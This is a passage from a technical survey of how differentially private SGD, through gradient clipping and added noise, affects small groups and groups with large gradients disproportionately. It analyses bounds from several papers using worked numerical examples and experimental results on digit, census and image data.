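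The noise also partly cancels from step to step, because each draw is independent. If the clipped average kept a length of 1 and the same direction for T steps, the gradients would add up to a length of T, but the noise only to about 2.05√T. The two would be about equal after four steps, and after 100 the noise would be about a fifth as long as the gradient sum. This is a favourable case, because real gradients change direction and shrink as the model improves. Over all 12,800 steps of the digit experiment, at a learning rate of 0.01, noise alone would move the parameters a distance of about 2.3.

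A small group benefits from the same geometry. If the 8s' clipped gradients all point one way, the 2.3 of them in an average batch sum to a gradient of length 2.3, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 0.8. The group error is then about 0.34, far below 225. For the 2s it is about 0.03, so the 8s' error is still about twelve times as large. The ratio between the groups' errors depends only on their sizes, whichever way we measure the noise.

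A larger dataset can offset the added noise in a larger model. Chen and colleagues derive a bound for a whole training run that has one term for noise and another for clipping bias. The noise term is proportional to √d/(nε), where d is the number of model parameters, n is the number of training examples, and ε is the privacy budget for the run. The clipping term disappears when the gradients are symmetric, but adding data does not by itself make them symmetric.

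### Comparing two upper bounds

A higher upper bound does not prove a larger error. Even for non-negative numbers, where the error is at least half the bound, we can be sure which of two groups has the larger error only if one bound is more than twice the other. With Laplace noise, the exact formula lowers the required ratio to about 1.5. In the first two-group example, the bounds were 4.25 and 0.34, which are far enough apart to show that the group with the higher bound has the larger error.

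When the bounds are closer together, the group with the higher bound can have the smaller error. Suppose C is 1 and the one-step ε is 0.4. One group has five members, each with a gradient of 1.6, and another has three members whose gradients are all below 1. The bounds are 1.10 for the five and 0.83 for the three, but the exact errors are 0.75 and 0.83. The group of five has the smaller error because the noise is divided among more members and some of it makes up for what clipping removed.

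When gradients within a group can cancel, the group with the larger clipping term can have the smaller error, however large the ratio between the two groups' terms. For example, a group with gradients +100 and −100 has a clipping term of 99 but no clipping bias, because the clipped gradients still cancel. A group with gradients +2 and +2 has a clipping term of only 1 but a clipping bias of 1. Both groups have two members and therefore the same noise error, so the second group has the larger total error.

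In some cases, the lower limit |G^k| − C can still show which group had the larger gradient error. If the reported digit norms are lengths of average gradients, the 8s had a larger error than the 2s, because the error for the 8s was at least 99, while the 2s' error from clipping and noise together was at most about 34. The limit doesn't show whether men or women in the Adult census data had the larger error, because both average gradients were shorter than C.

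### One step and a whole run

The bound weights noise error and clipping bias equally, but they accumulate differently over many steps. Esipova and colleagues point out that noise adds no bias and tends to cancel over training, while clipping that repeatedly disadvantages the same group builds up. If the clipping bias kept the same direction, its total over T steps would grow in proportion to T, while the total noise would grow in proportion to √T. After 12,800 steps, the ratio of clipping bias to noise would be about 113 times its value in a single step. This supports Xu and colleagues' emphasis on clipping, even though noise is the larger error in a single step of the digit experiment.

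The gradients in the bound are partly a result of earlier private steps, so a group's large gradients are both a cause and an effect of its losses. At the end of training, the average gradient norm of the 8s was 4.8 without privacy and 100 with DPSGD. For the 2s, the figures were 0.7 and 13.5.

In the Adult data, DPSGD even reversed which group had the larger average gradient norm. At the end of training without privacy, the norm was 0.08 for men and 0.11 for women. With DPSGD it was 0.41 for men and 0.12 for women, and men lost more accuracy. Someone who looked only at the finished non-private model would have expected women to lose more.

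A step with Gaussian noise has no single ε to put into the bound, because the value depends on δ and on whether the calculation accounts for the random sampling of batches. With σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a single step has an ε of about 6.3 for a person known to be in the batch. The total for the whole digit run is only slightly higher, at 6.55, because that calculation accounts for the random sampling. The noise multiplier σ gives the amount of noise directly, whereas putting either ε into C/ε gives the wrong amount.

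Even the total privacy loss calculated for a run depends on what an attacker is assumed to see. *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the usual method of adding up privacy losses assumes every intermediate model is public. If only the final model is released, that method overestimates the loss.

A run's ε depends on the noise multiplier σ, the share of the data in each batch and the number of steps. The clipping threshold C doesn't affect ε, because the noise grows in proportion to C. Two runs with the same ε can therefore clip the gradients of very different shares of the same group.

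## From gradient error to a group's loss

Gradient error harms a group only to the extent that it raises the group's loss, and the same error can raise the loss of one group but not another. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens* (Tran, Dinh and Fioretto, 2021) estimates how one step of DPSGD changes each group's expected loss, with separate terms for clipping and noise.

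### The loss after one step

A group's loss depends on the model's parameters, so we can picture it as a surface whose height is the loss. The gradient is the slope of this surface at the current parameters. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the surface's curvature, or how its slope changes as the parameters change. The Hessian's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, adds up the curvature along each parameter.

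Let g_a be the average gradient of group a and H_a the Hessian of its average loss. A small change v in the parameters changes the group's loss by about

⟨g_a, v⟩ + ½ vᵀH_a v.

The inner product ⟨g_a, v⟩ is positive if v leads uphill and negative if it leads downhill. The second part corrects for curvature.

Ordinary training changes the parameters by −ηg_B, where g_B is the average gradient of a random batch. DPSGD changes them by −η(ḡ_B + noise), where the bar marks an average of clipped gradients. Putting both changes into the formula and averaging over batches and noise gives three contributions to the group's expected loss. In the table, g_D and ḡ_D are averages over the whole training set.

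| Source | Change in group a's expected loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −η⟨g_a, g_D⟩ + (η²/2)·E[g_BᵀH_a g_B] |
| Clipping | η⟨g_a, g_D − ḡ_D⟩ + (η²/2)·(E[ḡ_BᵀH_a ḡ_B] − E[g_BᵀH_a g_B]) |
| Noise | (η²/2)·Tr(H_a)·C²σ²/b² |

The clipping and noise rows add up to the excess loss from one private step over an ordinary step from the same parameters. The approximation omits terms that shrink with the cube of the step length.

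Tran and colleagues omit the b² from the noise term in *Differentially Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens* (2021). Their algorithm adds noise to the sum of the gradients and then divides by the batch size b, so the variance in each coordinate is C²σ²/b². The proof in a preprint of the paper instead adds noise of variance C²σ² directly to the average. The printed term is therefore too large for their algorithm by a factor of b², which is 1,024 for the batches of 32 in their experiments. The mistake does not affect comparisons between groups, because b is the same for all of them, but it greatly exaggerates noise relative to clipping.

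The clipping row also connects the group bound of Xu and colleagues to loss. The error in the overall gradient, g_D − ḡ_D, is the sum of the groups' clipping errors, each weighted by the group's share of the data. A group's own clipping bias therefore affects its loss only in proportion to its share, and other groups' clipping also affects that loss.

Clipping can lower the loss for some groups. In the three-example problem of Chen and colleagues, the gradients at the best x are 4, 4 and −8, and clipping at C = 1 changes their average from 0 to 1/3. The leading clipping term is η·4·(0 − 1/3), or about −1.33η, for each of the two examples with gradient 4, and η·(−8)·(0 − 1/3), or about +2.67η, for the third. These terms sum to zero because the average gradient is zero at the minimum of the average loss, so clipping here at first only moves loss from the majority to the minority.

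### Why noise that averages zero still costs something

Where the loss surface curves upward, a push uphill raises the loss by more than the opposite push lowers it, so random pushes raise the loss on average. If the slope were constant, the increases and decreases would cancel out.

Suppose the losses of two groups both have a slope of 1 at the current value of a single parameter, and the noise moves this parameter by 0.1 in either direction. If the first group's loss has a curvature of 1, it changes by +0.105 or −0.095, an average increase of 0.005. If the second group's loss has a curvature of 9, the same noise changes it by +0.145 or −0.055, an average increase of 0.045, which is nine times as large.

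DPSGD adds independent noise with the same variance to each coordinate of the gradient. The effects of moving two different parameters together cancel on average, which leaves only the curvature along each parameter. The noise term therefore depends on the Hessian only through its trace.

The noise term does not depend on the group's size, so in a single step, noise raises a small group's loss no more than a large group's if their curvature is the same. In the group bound, by contrast, the noise error for the 8s in the digit experiment was 12 times that for the 2s.

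Tran and colleagues tested the link with curvature on a simpler private method, which trains a model normally and then adds Gaussian noise once to the finished parameters, so no later steps complicate the comparison. With noise of variance s² in each coordinate, a group's excess loss is about ½s²·Tr(H_a). They trained logistic regressions at privacy budgets from 0.005 to 0.5 and averaged 100 runs at each. Groups with a larger trace tended to have a larger excess loss, and the difference between groups shrank as the budget grew and the noise decreased.

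### Borderline cases and long inputs

In a logistic regression such as the census classifier, a person's gradient is (p − y)x and the trace of their Hessian is p(1 − p)·|x|², where p is the predicted probability. For an input of length 1, the gradient norm and the trace depend only on the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

| Probability of the correct answer | Gradient norm | Trace of the Hessian |
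|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Noise raises the loss most for people near the decision boundary, the line where the model switches from one answer to the other. The curvature of the loss at a probability of 0.5 is about 25 times what it is at 0.99. A small change in the parameters can also flip the model's answers for these people, so noise can reduce their accuracy as well as raise their loss.

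Clipping removes the most from the gradients of people whom the model confidently gets wrong, because their gradients are the longest. Their loss has almost no curvature, so noise barely affects it in that step. Private training can therefore raise the loss of a group with many confident errors mainly through clipping, and the loss of a group with many borderline cases mainly through noise.

With more than two classes, the factor p(1 − p) becomes 1 minus the sum of the squared predicted probabilities. Tran and colleagues prove that this quantity is largest when the model gives every class the same probability, and zero when the model is certain of one class, whether or not that class is correct.

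Longer inputs increase the excess loss from both clipping and noise. Doubling the length of an input, with the prediction unchanged, doubles the gradient and quadruples the curvature. In a linear model with squared error, the curvature depends only on the inputs' length, so adding noise to the finished parameters causes the same excess loss in two groups if the average squared length of their inputs is equal. Tran and colleagues reduced both the excess losses and the gap between groups by standardising each group's inputs separately. But, as they point out, the model's users then have to know each person's group when making a prediction.

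### Learning rate and the size of the two costs

The leading clipping term is proportional to the learning rate η and the noise term to η², so halving the learning rate halves the clipping term and quarters the noise term. Clipping also contributes an η² term that comes from curvature, but Tran and colleagues found it negligible when they tracked it in a small neural network.

If η is halved and the number of steps doubled to cover the same distance, the clipping terms add up to about the same total, while the total of the noise terms halves if the noise multiplier σ stays the same. But with σ unchanged, the extra steps use up more of the privacy budget. To keep the budget for the whole run fixed, σ² has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps, which cancels the reduction in the noise terms. So a lower learning rate reduces the effect of noise mainly when the user also accepts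 weaker privacy.

The digit experiment shows how different the two costs can be. Suppose the reported gradient norm of 100 for the 8s is the length of their average gradient. The 8s make up 0.9 per cent of the training images, and η was 0.01. Without clipping, their own gradients would lower their loss by about

0.01 × 0.0091 × 100² ≈ 0.91

in the next step, if we ignore curvature, which may matter for a change this large. With C = 1, their clipped gradients lower it by at most 0.009.

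The noise term for the same step is about 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ times the trace of the Hessian. For this term to equal that lost progress, the trace would have to be about 1.9 billion, an average curvature of over 4,000 for each of the 431,000 parameters. In a logistic regression with inputs between 0 and 1, the curvature along a parameter is at most 0.25. A neural network's loss can curve more sharply, but noise is still very unlikely to add as much to the 8s' loss as the clipping of their own gradients, even though noise was the larger gradient error. Clipping the other nine digits' gradients could add to the 8s' loss or offset part of the increase, and the reported norms are not enough to determine which.

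### How much larger the gradients have to be

For noise, comparing two groups is simple, because the one with the larger trace loses more. For clipping, Tran and colleagues prove only a sufficient condition. They assume that groups a and b make up the whole dataset, that the loss is convex, that the learning rate is small compared with the curvature, and that batches are large enough for the length of the average gradient to vary little. If p_a and p_b are the groups' shares of the data, then clipping costs group a more than group b whenever

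|g_a|·(p_a − p_a²/2) ≥ (5/2)·C + |g_b|·(1 + p_b + p_b²/2).

If C and |g_b| are both 1 and the groups are of equal size, the condition requires |g_a| to be at least 11. If group a is instead a minority of 10 per cent, |g_a| must be at least about 51. The factor p_a − p_a²/2 is at most a half, so the condition always requires the norm of group a's average gradient to be at least 5C.

The digit experiment doesn't meet the condition, even ignoring that a neural network's loss is not convex. With a gradient norm of 100 for the 8s, the left side is 0.91, while the right side is at least 2.5. Their gradient norm would have to be about 274 to meet the condition, even if all the other digits had an average gradient of zero.

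The thresholds are high partly because the proof must cover gradients pointing in any direction, and partly because it rounds loosely. We can lower them from 51 to about 20 and from 11 to about 4.6 by skipping some of the rounding, while still assuming the worst-case directions. If all the gradients within each group are identical, both groups' gradients point the same way, and C and |g_b| still equal 1, the leading term is larger for a whenever |g_a| is above 1.

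A group that fails the condition may still lose more from clipping, or it may lose less. Suppose a is a minority of 10 per cent whose gradients are all +3, the majority's gradients are all −2, and C is 1. The overall average is −1.5 before clipping and −0.8 after. The leading clipping term is 3 × (−0.7)η = −2.1η for the minority and (−2) × (−0.7)η = +1.4η for the majority. The minority has the longer gradients but gains from clipping, because clipping reduces the size of the majority's contribution to the average by 0.9 and the minority's by only 0.2.

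The theorem therefore guarantees that the group with larger gradient norms has more excess loss from clipping in that step, whatever the gradients' directions, but only if the difference in norms is large enough. The experiments suggest that larger norms often go with larger excess loss even when the difference is well below the theorem's thresholds. On data about shellfish, departing customers and credit card defaults, Tran and colleagues found that the group with larger gradient norms also had the larger excess loss, and that a higher C reduced the norms.

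### Noise over a whole run

The noise term for one step ignores group size, but size matters again once training has many steps in which to correct the effects of earlier noise. Consider a parameter w that affects only group a. Its best value is 0, the group's loss has curvature h along it, and the group's share of the data is p. Without clipping, each step changes w to

w − η(p·h·w + noise).

The gradient pulls w back towards 0 and the noise, with standard deviation s, pushes it away. The two balance when the variance of w is about ηs²/(2ph). The group's excess loss is half the curvature times this variance:

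½·h·ηs²/(2ph) = ηs²/(4p).

The curvature cancels out because a sharply curved loss rises more for a given displacement but also produces larger gradients, which correct the displacement faster. The share p remains because a small group contributes little to the average gradient and so corrects its own parameters slowly. In this calculation, a group with 10 per cent of the data loses nine times as much to noise as a group with 90 per cent. The balance takes about 1/(ηph) steps to develop, so in a short run curvature still determines how much loss the noise adds.

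In practice, groups share most of the model's parameters, and gradients are clipped. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analyse a whole training run of a small neural network with clipping. (Neither worked on the earlier papers by Xu and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues.) Each input has two patches, one containing a feature that identifies the class and the other containing random values that are irrelevant to it. Each of the two classes has a common feature and a rare one, which makes four groups.

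Their bound on a group's test loss depends on three quantities:

- the group's share of the training data, γ;
- the clipping factor, Λ = C/(u + q), where u is the length of the group's feature and q is the typical length of the irrelevant patch;
- the feature-to-noise ratio, F = u/σ_n, where σ_n is the standard deviation of the noise in the average gradient, or σC/b in the notation of DPSGD.

A low clipping factor means severe clipping, because gradients in this network can be about as long as u + q. Apart from constant factors, the test loss after T steps is at most

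(initial loss)·exp(−Λγu²T/m) + 1/(√n·γΛ) + m/(γΛF),

where m is the number of neurons per class and n is the number of training examples. The first term disappears as training continues, and the second shrinks with more data. The third is the cost of noise. It does not shrink with further training, and for a fixed privacy budget it grows in proportion to √T, because a longer run needs more noise at each step.

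### Large gradients from signal and from irrelevant input

A stronger feature makes a group's gradients longer, so the clipping factor falls. Xu and Chen conclude that groups with larger gradients learn their features less well. But a stronger feature also raises the feature-to-noise ratio, and the cost of noise depends on the product of the two:

ΛF = (C/σ_n)·u/(u + q).

This product rises with u. In one training step, clipping shrinks a gradient of length u + q to length C, so the part along the feature has length Cu/(u + q). That part changes the model's score for an input with the feature by Cu²/(u + q), while the noise changes it by about σ_n·u. Dividing the first change by the second gives ΛF. A stronger feature increases both changes, but it increases the first by a larger factor.

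Irrelevant input has the opposite effect. If q grows and u stays the same, the gradients become longer, but clipping removes more of the useful part and the product falls. The fraction u/(u + q) is 0.67 when u = 4 and q = 2, but 0.33 when u = 2 and q = 4. The gradient length and clipping factor are the same in both cases, but the bound on the extra loss from noise is twice as high in the second. We therefore cannot tell from gradient length alone which group will lose more. Xu and Chen give every group the same kind of irrelevant patch, so comparing groups that differ in q goes slightly beyond their theorem.

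The clipping bound C cancels out of the noise cost because σ_n is σC/b, which makes the ratio C/σ_n equal to b/σ. When nearly all gradients are longer than C, lowering C shrinks the gradients and the noise by the same factor. C then affects how fast the model learns, but not the balance between signal and noise.

Because of a simplification, the second term of the bound grows as Λ falls, and so gets worse with a stronger feature, which appears to contradict this account. In the longer expression from which Xu and Chen derive the bound, every error term either falls as u increases or does not depend on it. The longer expression also contains a term for the noise that the model picks up through the irrelevant patch. Apart from constants, this term is q/u times the noise term in the final bound, so the final bound understates the effect of noise on groups with weak features.

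Xu and Chen also prove a lower bound on the expected loss after a long training run. It contains a noise term proportional to q²/(γF²), so noise raises the minimum loss more for small groups and groups with weak features. The clipping factor does not appear in this bound, so although clipping can raise the upper bound on a group's loss, the theory does not prove that more severe clipping must raise the loss itself.

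Several of the theory's assumptions differ from the conditions of ordinary private training. The batch must be a fixed fraction of the dataset, whereas a batch in the digit experiment held less than half a per cent of the images. Every feature must be much stronger than the noise in each coordinate. The features of different groups must also be at right angles to one another, so clipping can slow the learning of a feature but cannot make one group's feature conflict with another's. This excludes conflicts like the one in the three-example problem.

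### Tests of the two-layer theory

Xu and Chen first trained their network on 450 artificial examples with q = 2. The table also lists the increase in loss from noise that their bound implies for each group, relative to the first group, if the hidden constants are the same for all four.

| Group | Feature length u | Share of data | u/(u + q) | Relative noise cost in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
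| Class 1, common | 4 | 44% | 0.67 | 1 |
| Class 1, rare | 2 | 22% | 0.50 | 2.7 |
| Class 2, common | 1.5 | 22% | 0.43 | 3.1 |
| Class 2, rare | 0.5 | 11% | 0.20 | 13.3 |

In the experiment, groups with stronger features had lower test loss, and the gaps widened as the noise increased. This agrees with the bound, but the groups with stronger features were mostly also larger. Only the two middle groups had the same share of the data, and their features were almost equally strong, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of group size and feature strength. In the bound, group size accounts for a factor of 4 in the last group's extra loss from privacy, and feature strength for a factor of 3.3.

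In a test on handwritten digits, Xu and Chen varied only the number of training images of the digit 5. They kept 3,000 images of every other digit and used a total privacy budget of ε = 3. Accuracy on the 5s was 97 per cent with 3,000 images, 96 with 1,000, 93 with 500 and 71 with 100.

To weaken the features instead, they added padding around every image and shrank it back to its original size. As the padding ratio rose from zero to 75 per cent, accuracy fell from 97 to 86 per cent on digits and from 58 to 46 per cent on CIFAR-10's small photographs. With a vision transformer, a different kind of network, accuracy on the digits fell only from 93 to 91 per cent.

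Xu and Chen found that private models perform worse on rare classes and weak features, but they do not report non-private accuracy for either test, so it is unclear how much of the difference privacy causes. A model trained without privacy would probably also do worse on a digit with only 100 examples, or on objects that cover fewer pixels. The sharp drop between 500 and 100 images fits their simulation with two equally large classes, where noise had little effect on accuracy up to a certain level and then reduced it sharply, even though their loss bound rises gradually. A group with weak features can reach that level while other groups still seem unaffected.

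## Clipping that turns the gradient and clipping that shortens it

The group bound of Xu and colleagues and the clipping theorem of Tran and colleagues both compare groups by the length of their gradients. Esipova and colleagues argue that most of the disparity between groups comes from a change in the direction of the batch gradient, which they call gradient misalignment. Clipping causes this change by shortening some gradients more than others, and the model is then updated in a different direction.

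Suppose a model has two parameters and a batch holds ten gradients, nine of them (1, 0) and one (0, 9). Their average is (0.9, 0.9), which points 45 degrees from the first axis. With C = 1, clipping leaves the nine unchanged and shortens the tenth to (0, 1). The average becomes (0.9, 0.1), about 6 degrees from the first axis.

To first order, a step lowers an example's loss by the learning rate η times the inner product of the example's gradient with the batch gradient. For the lone example, clipping cuts this product by eight ninths, from 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 to 9 × 0.1 = 0.9. For each of the other nine, it stays at 0.9.

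### Splitting the clipping loss

Clipping also shortened the average in this example, from 1.27 to 0.91. We can separate the two errors by making the changes one at a time. Shortening the average without turning it gives (0.64, 0.64), and the lone example's product falls from 8.1 to 5.76. Turning the shortened average to (0.9, 0.1) then lowers the product to 0.9. The length error therefore accounts for 2.34 of the lone example's drop, and the direction error for 4.86. For each of the other nine examples, the product falls by 0.26 when the average is shortened and rises by the same amount when it is turned.

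Esipova and colleagues divide the clipping part of a group's excess loss the same way. Let g_B be the batch gradient, ḡ_B the average of the clipped gradients, and r = |ḡ_B|/|g_B| the ratio of their lengths. As before, g_a is the average gradient of group a and H_a is the Hessian of its loss.

| Error | Contribution to group a's excess loss in one step |
|---|---|
| Length | η·E[(1 − r)·⟨g_a, g_B⟩] + (η²/2)·E[(r² − 1)·g_BᵀH_a g_B] |
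| Direction | η·E[⟨g_a, r·g_B − ḡ_B⟩] + (η²/2)·E[ḡ_BᵀH_a ḡ_B − r²·g_BᵀH_a g_B] |

The two rows add up to Tran and colleagues' clipping term. If clipping doesn't change the gradient's direction, ḡ_B equals r·g_B and the second row is zero.

The split is not unique, as Esipova and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. If we turn the average before shortening it, the lone example loses 6.84 to the change in direction and 0.36 to the change in length. The total is still 7.2, but the share due to direction rises from 68 to 95 per cent.

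### A condition with angles

Let φ_a be the angle between group a's gradient and the batch gradient before clipping, and φ̄_a the angle after it. The leading part of the direction row is then

η·|g_a|·E[|ḡ_B|·(cos φ_a − cos φ̄_a)].

The direction error harms a group when clipping turns the batch gradient away from the group's gradient, and the harm grows with the length of the group's gradient. The group benefits when clipping turns the batch gradient towards the group's gradient.

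Esipova and colleagues use this to give a sufficient condition for group a to lose more than group b from the direction error. They assume a convex loss and a learning rate no larger than the inverse of the sharpest curvature in any group's loss. The condition is

|g_a|·E[|ḡ_B|(cos φ_a − cos φ̄_a)] > |g_b|·E[|ḡ_B|(cos φ_b − cos φ̄_b)] + E[|ḡ_B|²].

The last term accounts for the worst-case effect of curvature. In the ten-gradient example, the left side is 4.86 and the right side is −0.26 + 0.82 = 0.56, so the condition holds. Tran and colleagues' condition fails on the same batch because its left side is 0.86 and its right side is 4.8.

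The two conditions also gave different results on real data. Each can be rearranged as a lower bound on the difference between two groups' losses. When Esipova and colleagues computed both bounds during training on the Adult census data, their own followed the true difference, but the bound of Tran and colleagues was negative at every iteration, so it never showed which group's loss was larger.

The gradient norms that Xu and colleagues reported for the same dataset, 0.41 for men and 0.12 for women with C = 0.5, suggest why. With these norms, the condition of Tran and colleagues would show that men lose more if 0.18 exceeded 1.42, and that women lose more if 0.03 exceeded 2.03. Neither inequality holds, so the condition does not show which group loses more.

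The comparison is a little uneven because the older bound covers the whole clipping loss and uses only norms, group sizes and C, while the newer one covers only the direction part and uses the clipped and unclipped gradients of each batch. The newer bound should therefore be tighter. Both proofs assume a convex loss, but the loss in Esipova and colleagues' experiments was not convex, so neither bound was guaranteed to hold there. The result shows that angles provide information that norms lack, but not how much of the total loss comes from direction.

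### Training with only one of the errors

Esipova and colleagues tested the two errors separately on handwritten digits, again with few images of the 8. They added no noise. In one run, each batch gradient kept its true direction but had the length of the clipped gradient. In the other, it had the clipped gradient's direction but kept its original length.

| Test accuracy | Digit 2 (common) | Digit 8 (rare) | Difference |
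|---|---|---|---|
| Length error only | 99.0% | 93.5% | 5.5 points |
| Direction error only | 96.8% | 84.1% | 12.7 points |

Accuracy was clearly lower with the direction error than with the length error, and most of the difference was on the rare digit. But the experiment had no baseline run with neither error. Elsewhere in the paper, the non-private model reached 98.0 per cent on the 2s and 84.3 per cent on the 8s. Compared with that model, accuracy with the direction error was 1.2 points lower on the 2s and only 0.2 points lower on the 8s, while accuracy on the 8s with the length error was 9.2 points higher.

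One possible explanation is that the baseline used different training settings, such as another learning rate. Another is that shorter steps kept training stable, as clipping the batch average does in ordinary training. Either way, the test ranks the two errors but does not measure how much harm either one does.

The design also biases the comparison towards finding direction to be the main cause. In DPSGD, clipping that turns the gradient usually shortens it too, so the model takes a small step in the wrong direction, whereas the direction-only run took a full-length one. That run corresponds to the second order of splitting in the ten-gradient example, in which direction accounted for 95 per cent of the lone example's loss.

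### When long gradients cost a group more

Four versions of the ten-gradient batch, all with C = 1, show what the claim changes. The last two columns give the share of first-order progress that each example keeps after clipping.

| Nine gradients | One gradient | Clipping bias of the batch | Turn | Kept by the nine | Kept by the one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 9) | 0.8 | 39° | 100% | 11% |
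| (9, 0) | (0, 9) | 7.2 | 0° | 11% | 11% |
| (1, 0) | (9, 0) | 0.8 | 0° | 56% | 56% |
| (9, 0) | (0, 1) | 7.2 | 6° | 11% | 100% |

In the second batch all the gradients are equally long, so clipping shrinks them by the same factor and the average keeps its direction. In the third, the lone gradient is nine times as long as the others but points the same way, so clipping does not change the average's direction either. Long gradients put a group at a relative disadvantage only if they are longer than other groups' gradients and point in a different direction. In the last batch the majority has the long gradients, so clipping turns the average towards the minority.

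The size of the clipping bias is a poor guide to how clipping affects the groups. The bias is nine times as large in the second batch as in the first, but clipping treats the groups unequally only in the first. Sedrakyan, Grosshans and Kashefi (2026), in *Private training in quantum machine learning*, similarly note that the size of the bias is not enough to judge its effect on training. They also track the cosine of the angle between the clipped and the true gradient. If this cosine stays near 1, even severe clipping may only rescale the step, but in the first batch the cosine is 0.78.

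In the third batch, all gradients point the same way, which is the case Xu and colleagues analysed. Under the group bound, the lone example has a clipping term of 8 and the other nine have none, yet all ten keep the same share of their progress.

Xu and Chen's theory focuses on gradient norms, but it is consistent with this account because it assumes that the groups' features are orthogonal to each other, as in the first batch.

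Misalignment and group size are compatible explanations, although Demelius and colleagues list them separately. When a group's gradients are long because the group is small, their length does harm because clipping them changes the direction of the batch gradient.

### Delay and lasting harm

When the lone example's gradient is at right angles to those of the nine common examples, a direction error mainly delays learning. Once the model fits the common examples, their gradients shrink towards zero, while the lone example still contributes its clipped 0.1 along the second axis. The model therefore keeps moving along that axis and, with enough steps, fits the lone example too.

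Clipping can do permanent harm when the groups' gradients point in opposite directions. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) gives an example without noise in which a model estimates the mean of some numbers. About 60 per cent of them are near 0 and 40 per cent near 1, so the right answer is 0.4. The clipping bound adapts to the gradients and shrinks as the model fits the majority better. Eventually every minority gradient has the same tiny length, the direction of the step depends only on how many gradients point each way, and the estimate goes to 0.

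When the estimate, which is the only parameter, is 0.2, the majority's gradients are +0.2 and the minority's are −0.8. The average is −0.2, so a step without clipping raises the estimate. Clipping with C = 0.1 changes the gradients to +0.1 and −0.1 and the average to +0.02, so the step lowers the estimate, which is the wrong direction.

A fixed bound causes the same problem in a milder form. For any C below 0.6, the estimate settles at two thirds of C, where the clipped gradients average to zero, so more steps or a higher learning rate cannot move it.

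### The price of a higher learning rate

A length error looks easier to repair. In the second batch of the table, clipping shrinks the average gradient to a ninth of its length, and a learning rate nine times as high restores the original step exactly. In *Analyzing and Optimizing Perturbation of DP-SGD Geometrically*, Duan, Hu and colleagues (2025) similarly find that only noise in a gradient's direction seriously harms training, because tuning the clipping bound and the learning rate can reduce the effect of noise on its length.

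However, the loss from noise grows with the square of the learning rate, so a ninefold increase in the rate makes that loss 81 times as large in each step. For a fixed privacy budget over the whole run, taking nine times as many steps or raising C to 9 increases the loss from noise by about the same amount.

Scaling all gradients by a single factor, the idea behind the remedy of Esipova and colleagues, removes the direction error. But the factor has to be small enough to bring the longest gradient within the clipping bound, so the sum may become very short while the noise stays the same. Moradi Kalarde, Bereyhi and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Adaptive Sigmoid Clipping for Balancing the Direction–Magnitude Mismatch Trade-off*.

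Scaling all gradients by a common factor shortens their sum more than ordinary clipping does, by an amount that depends on how unequal the gradients are. In an example with two gradients, Moradi Kalarde and colleagues clip (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.08, 0.05) at C = 0.1, which turns their sum by about 37 degrees. A common factor would keep the sum's direction and make it only a fifth shorter than with ordinary clipping. In the ten-gradient example, the common factor is 1/9 and the average becomes (0.1, 0.1), with a length of 0.14 compared with 0.91 under ordinary clipping.

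With a noise multiplier of 1, the noise in that average has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate. The gradient along the second axis, which matters to the lone example, is 0.1 under either method, so the common factor doesn't give that example a clearer signal. Along the first axis, the common factor reduces the gradient from 0.9 to 0.1, which removes the advantage of the other nine examples. Multiplying the learning rate by nine then restores every example's original progress, but it also raises the standard deviation of the noise to 0.9 in each coordinate.

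Whether raising the learning rate helps a group overall depends on the noise and on the curvature of the group's loss. In the digit experiment of Xu and colleagues, there was probably some room to raise it. At ten times their learning rate, the expected increase in the 8s' loss from noise in one step would match the decrease from their own clipped gradients only if the average curvature per parameter were above about 4. A smaller privacy budget leaves less room, and the extra noise does the most harm to groups whose loss curves sharply, which may not be the groups that clipping harmed. A high learning rate can also make training unstable even without noise.

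Noise also turns the gradient, by about 64 degrees or more per step in the digit experiment. Unlike the turn from clipping, the turns from noise partly cancel over a training run.

Moradi Kalarde and colleagues tried a clipping curve that preserves more of the differences in length between gradients but makes their sum somewhat shorter. On ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, it brought the clipped gradients closer to the true direction than ordinary clipping did and raised accuracy from 62.0 to 64.7 per cent, at a total ε of 8. On handwritten digits, at a total ε of 3, both methods reached 98.1 per cent. Reducing the direction error can therefore raise overall accuracy despite the shorter sum, but these figures cover all classes together and do not show whether the rarest class gains.

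## Why some groups have larger gradients, and what they lost in experiments

An example's gradient is large when the model's prediction is badly wrong, or when small changes in the model's parameters change its output a lot. A group can have large gradients because it has few examples, because its outcomes are hard to predict, or because its inputs are large. Private training can also keep a group's gradients large by slowing the model's learning on that group.

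### Few examples

The clearest evidence on group size comes from Xu and colleagues, who trained on handwritten digits twice, once with all the 8s and once with only 500.

| Training images of an 8 | Total ε | Accuracy drop for the 2s | Accuracy drop for the 8s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,851 | 6.23 | 8.5 points | 7.2 points |
| 500 | 6.55 | 7.1 points | 68.1 points |

When the model was trained on all the images, DPSGD reduced accuracy slightly less on the 8s than on the 2s. The later difference was therefore caused by the shortage of examples, not the shape of the digit.

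In the run with 500 images, the average gradient norm of the 8s at the end of training was about seven times that of the 2s, both with and without privacy. DPSGD made both norms about 20 times as large, raising the 8s' norm from 4.76 to about 100. The 8s had larger gradients than the 2s because there were fewer 8s, but private training caused most of the size of both digits' gradients under DPSGD.

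Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2020), in *Neither Private Nor Fair*, tested milder imbalances. They trained a network to detect smiles in 30,000 photographs of celebrities, and varied the share of men from 30 per cent down to 0.1 per cent (30 photographs). With 30 per cent men, DPSGD widened the accuracy gap between women and men by about 5 points, whether the total privacy budget was 16.2 or 4.98. With 0.1 per cent men, it widened the gap by 19 points at the larger budget and 52 at the smaller.

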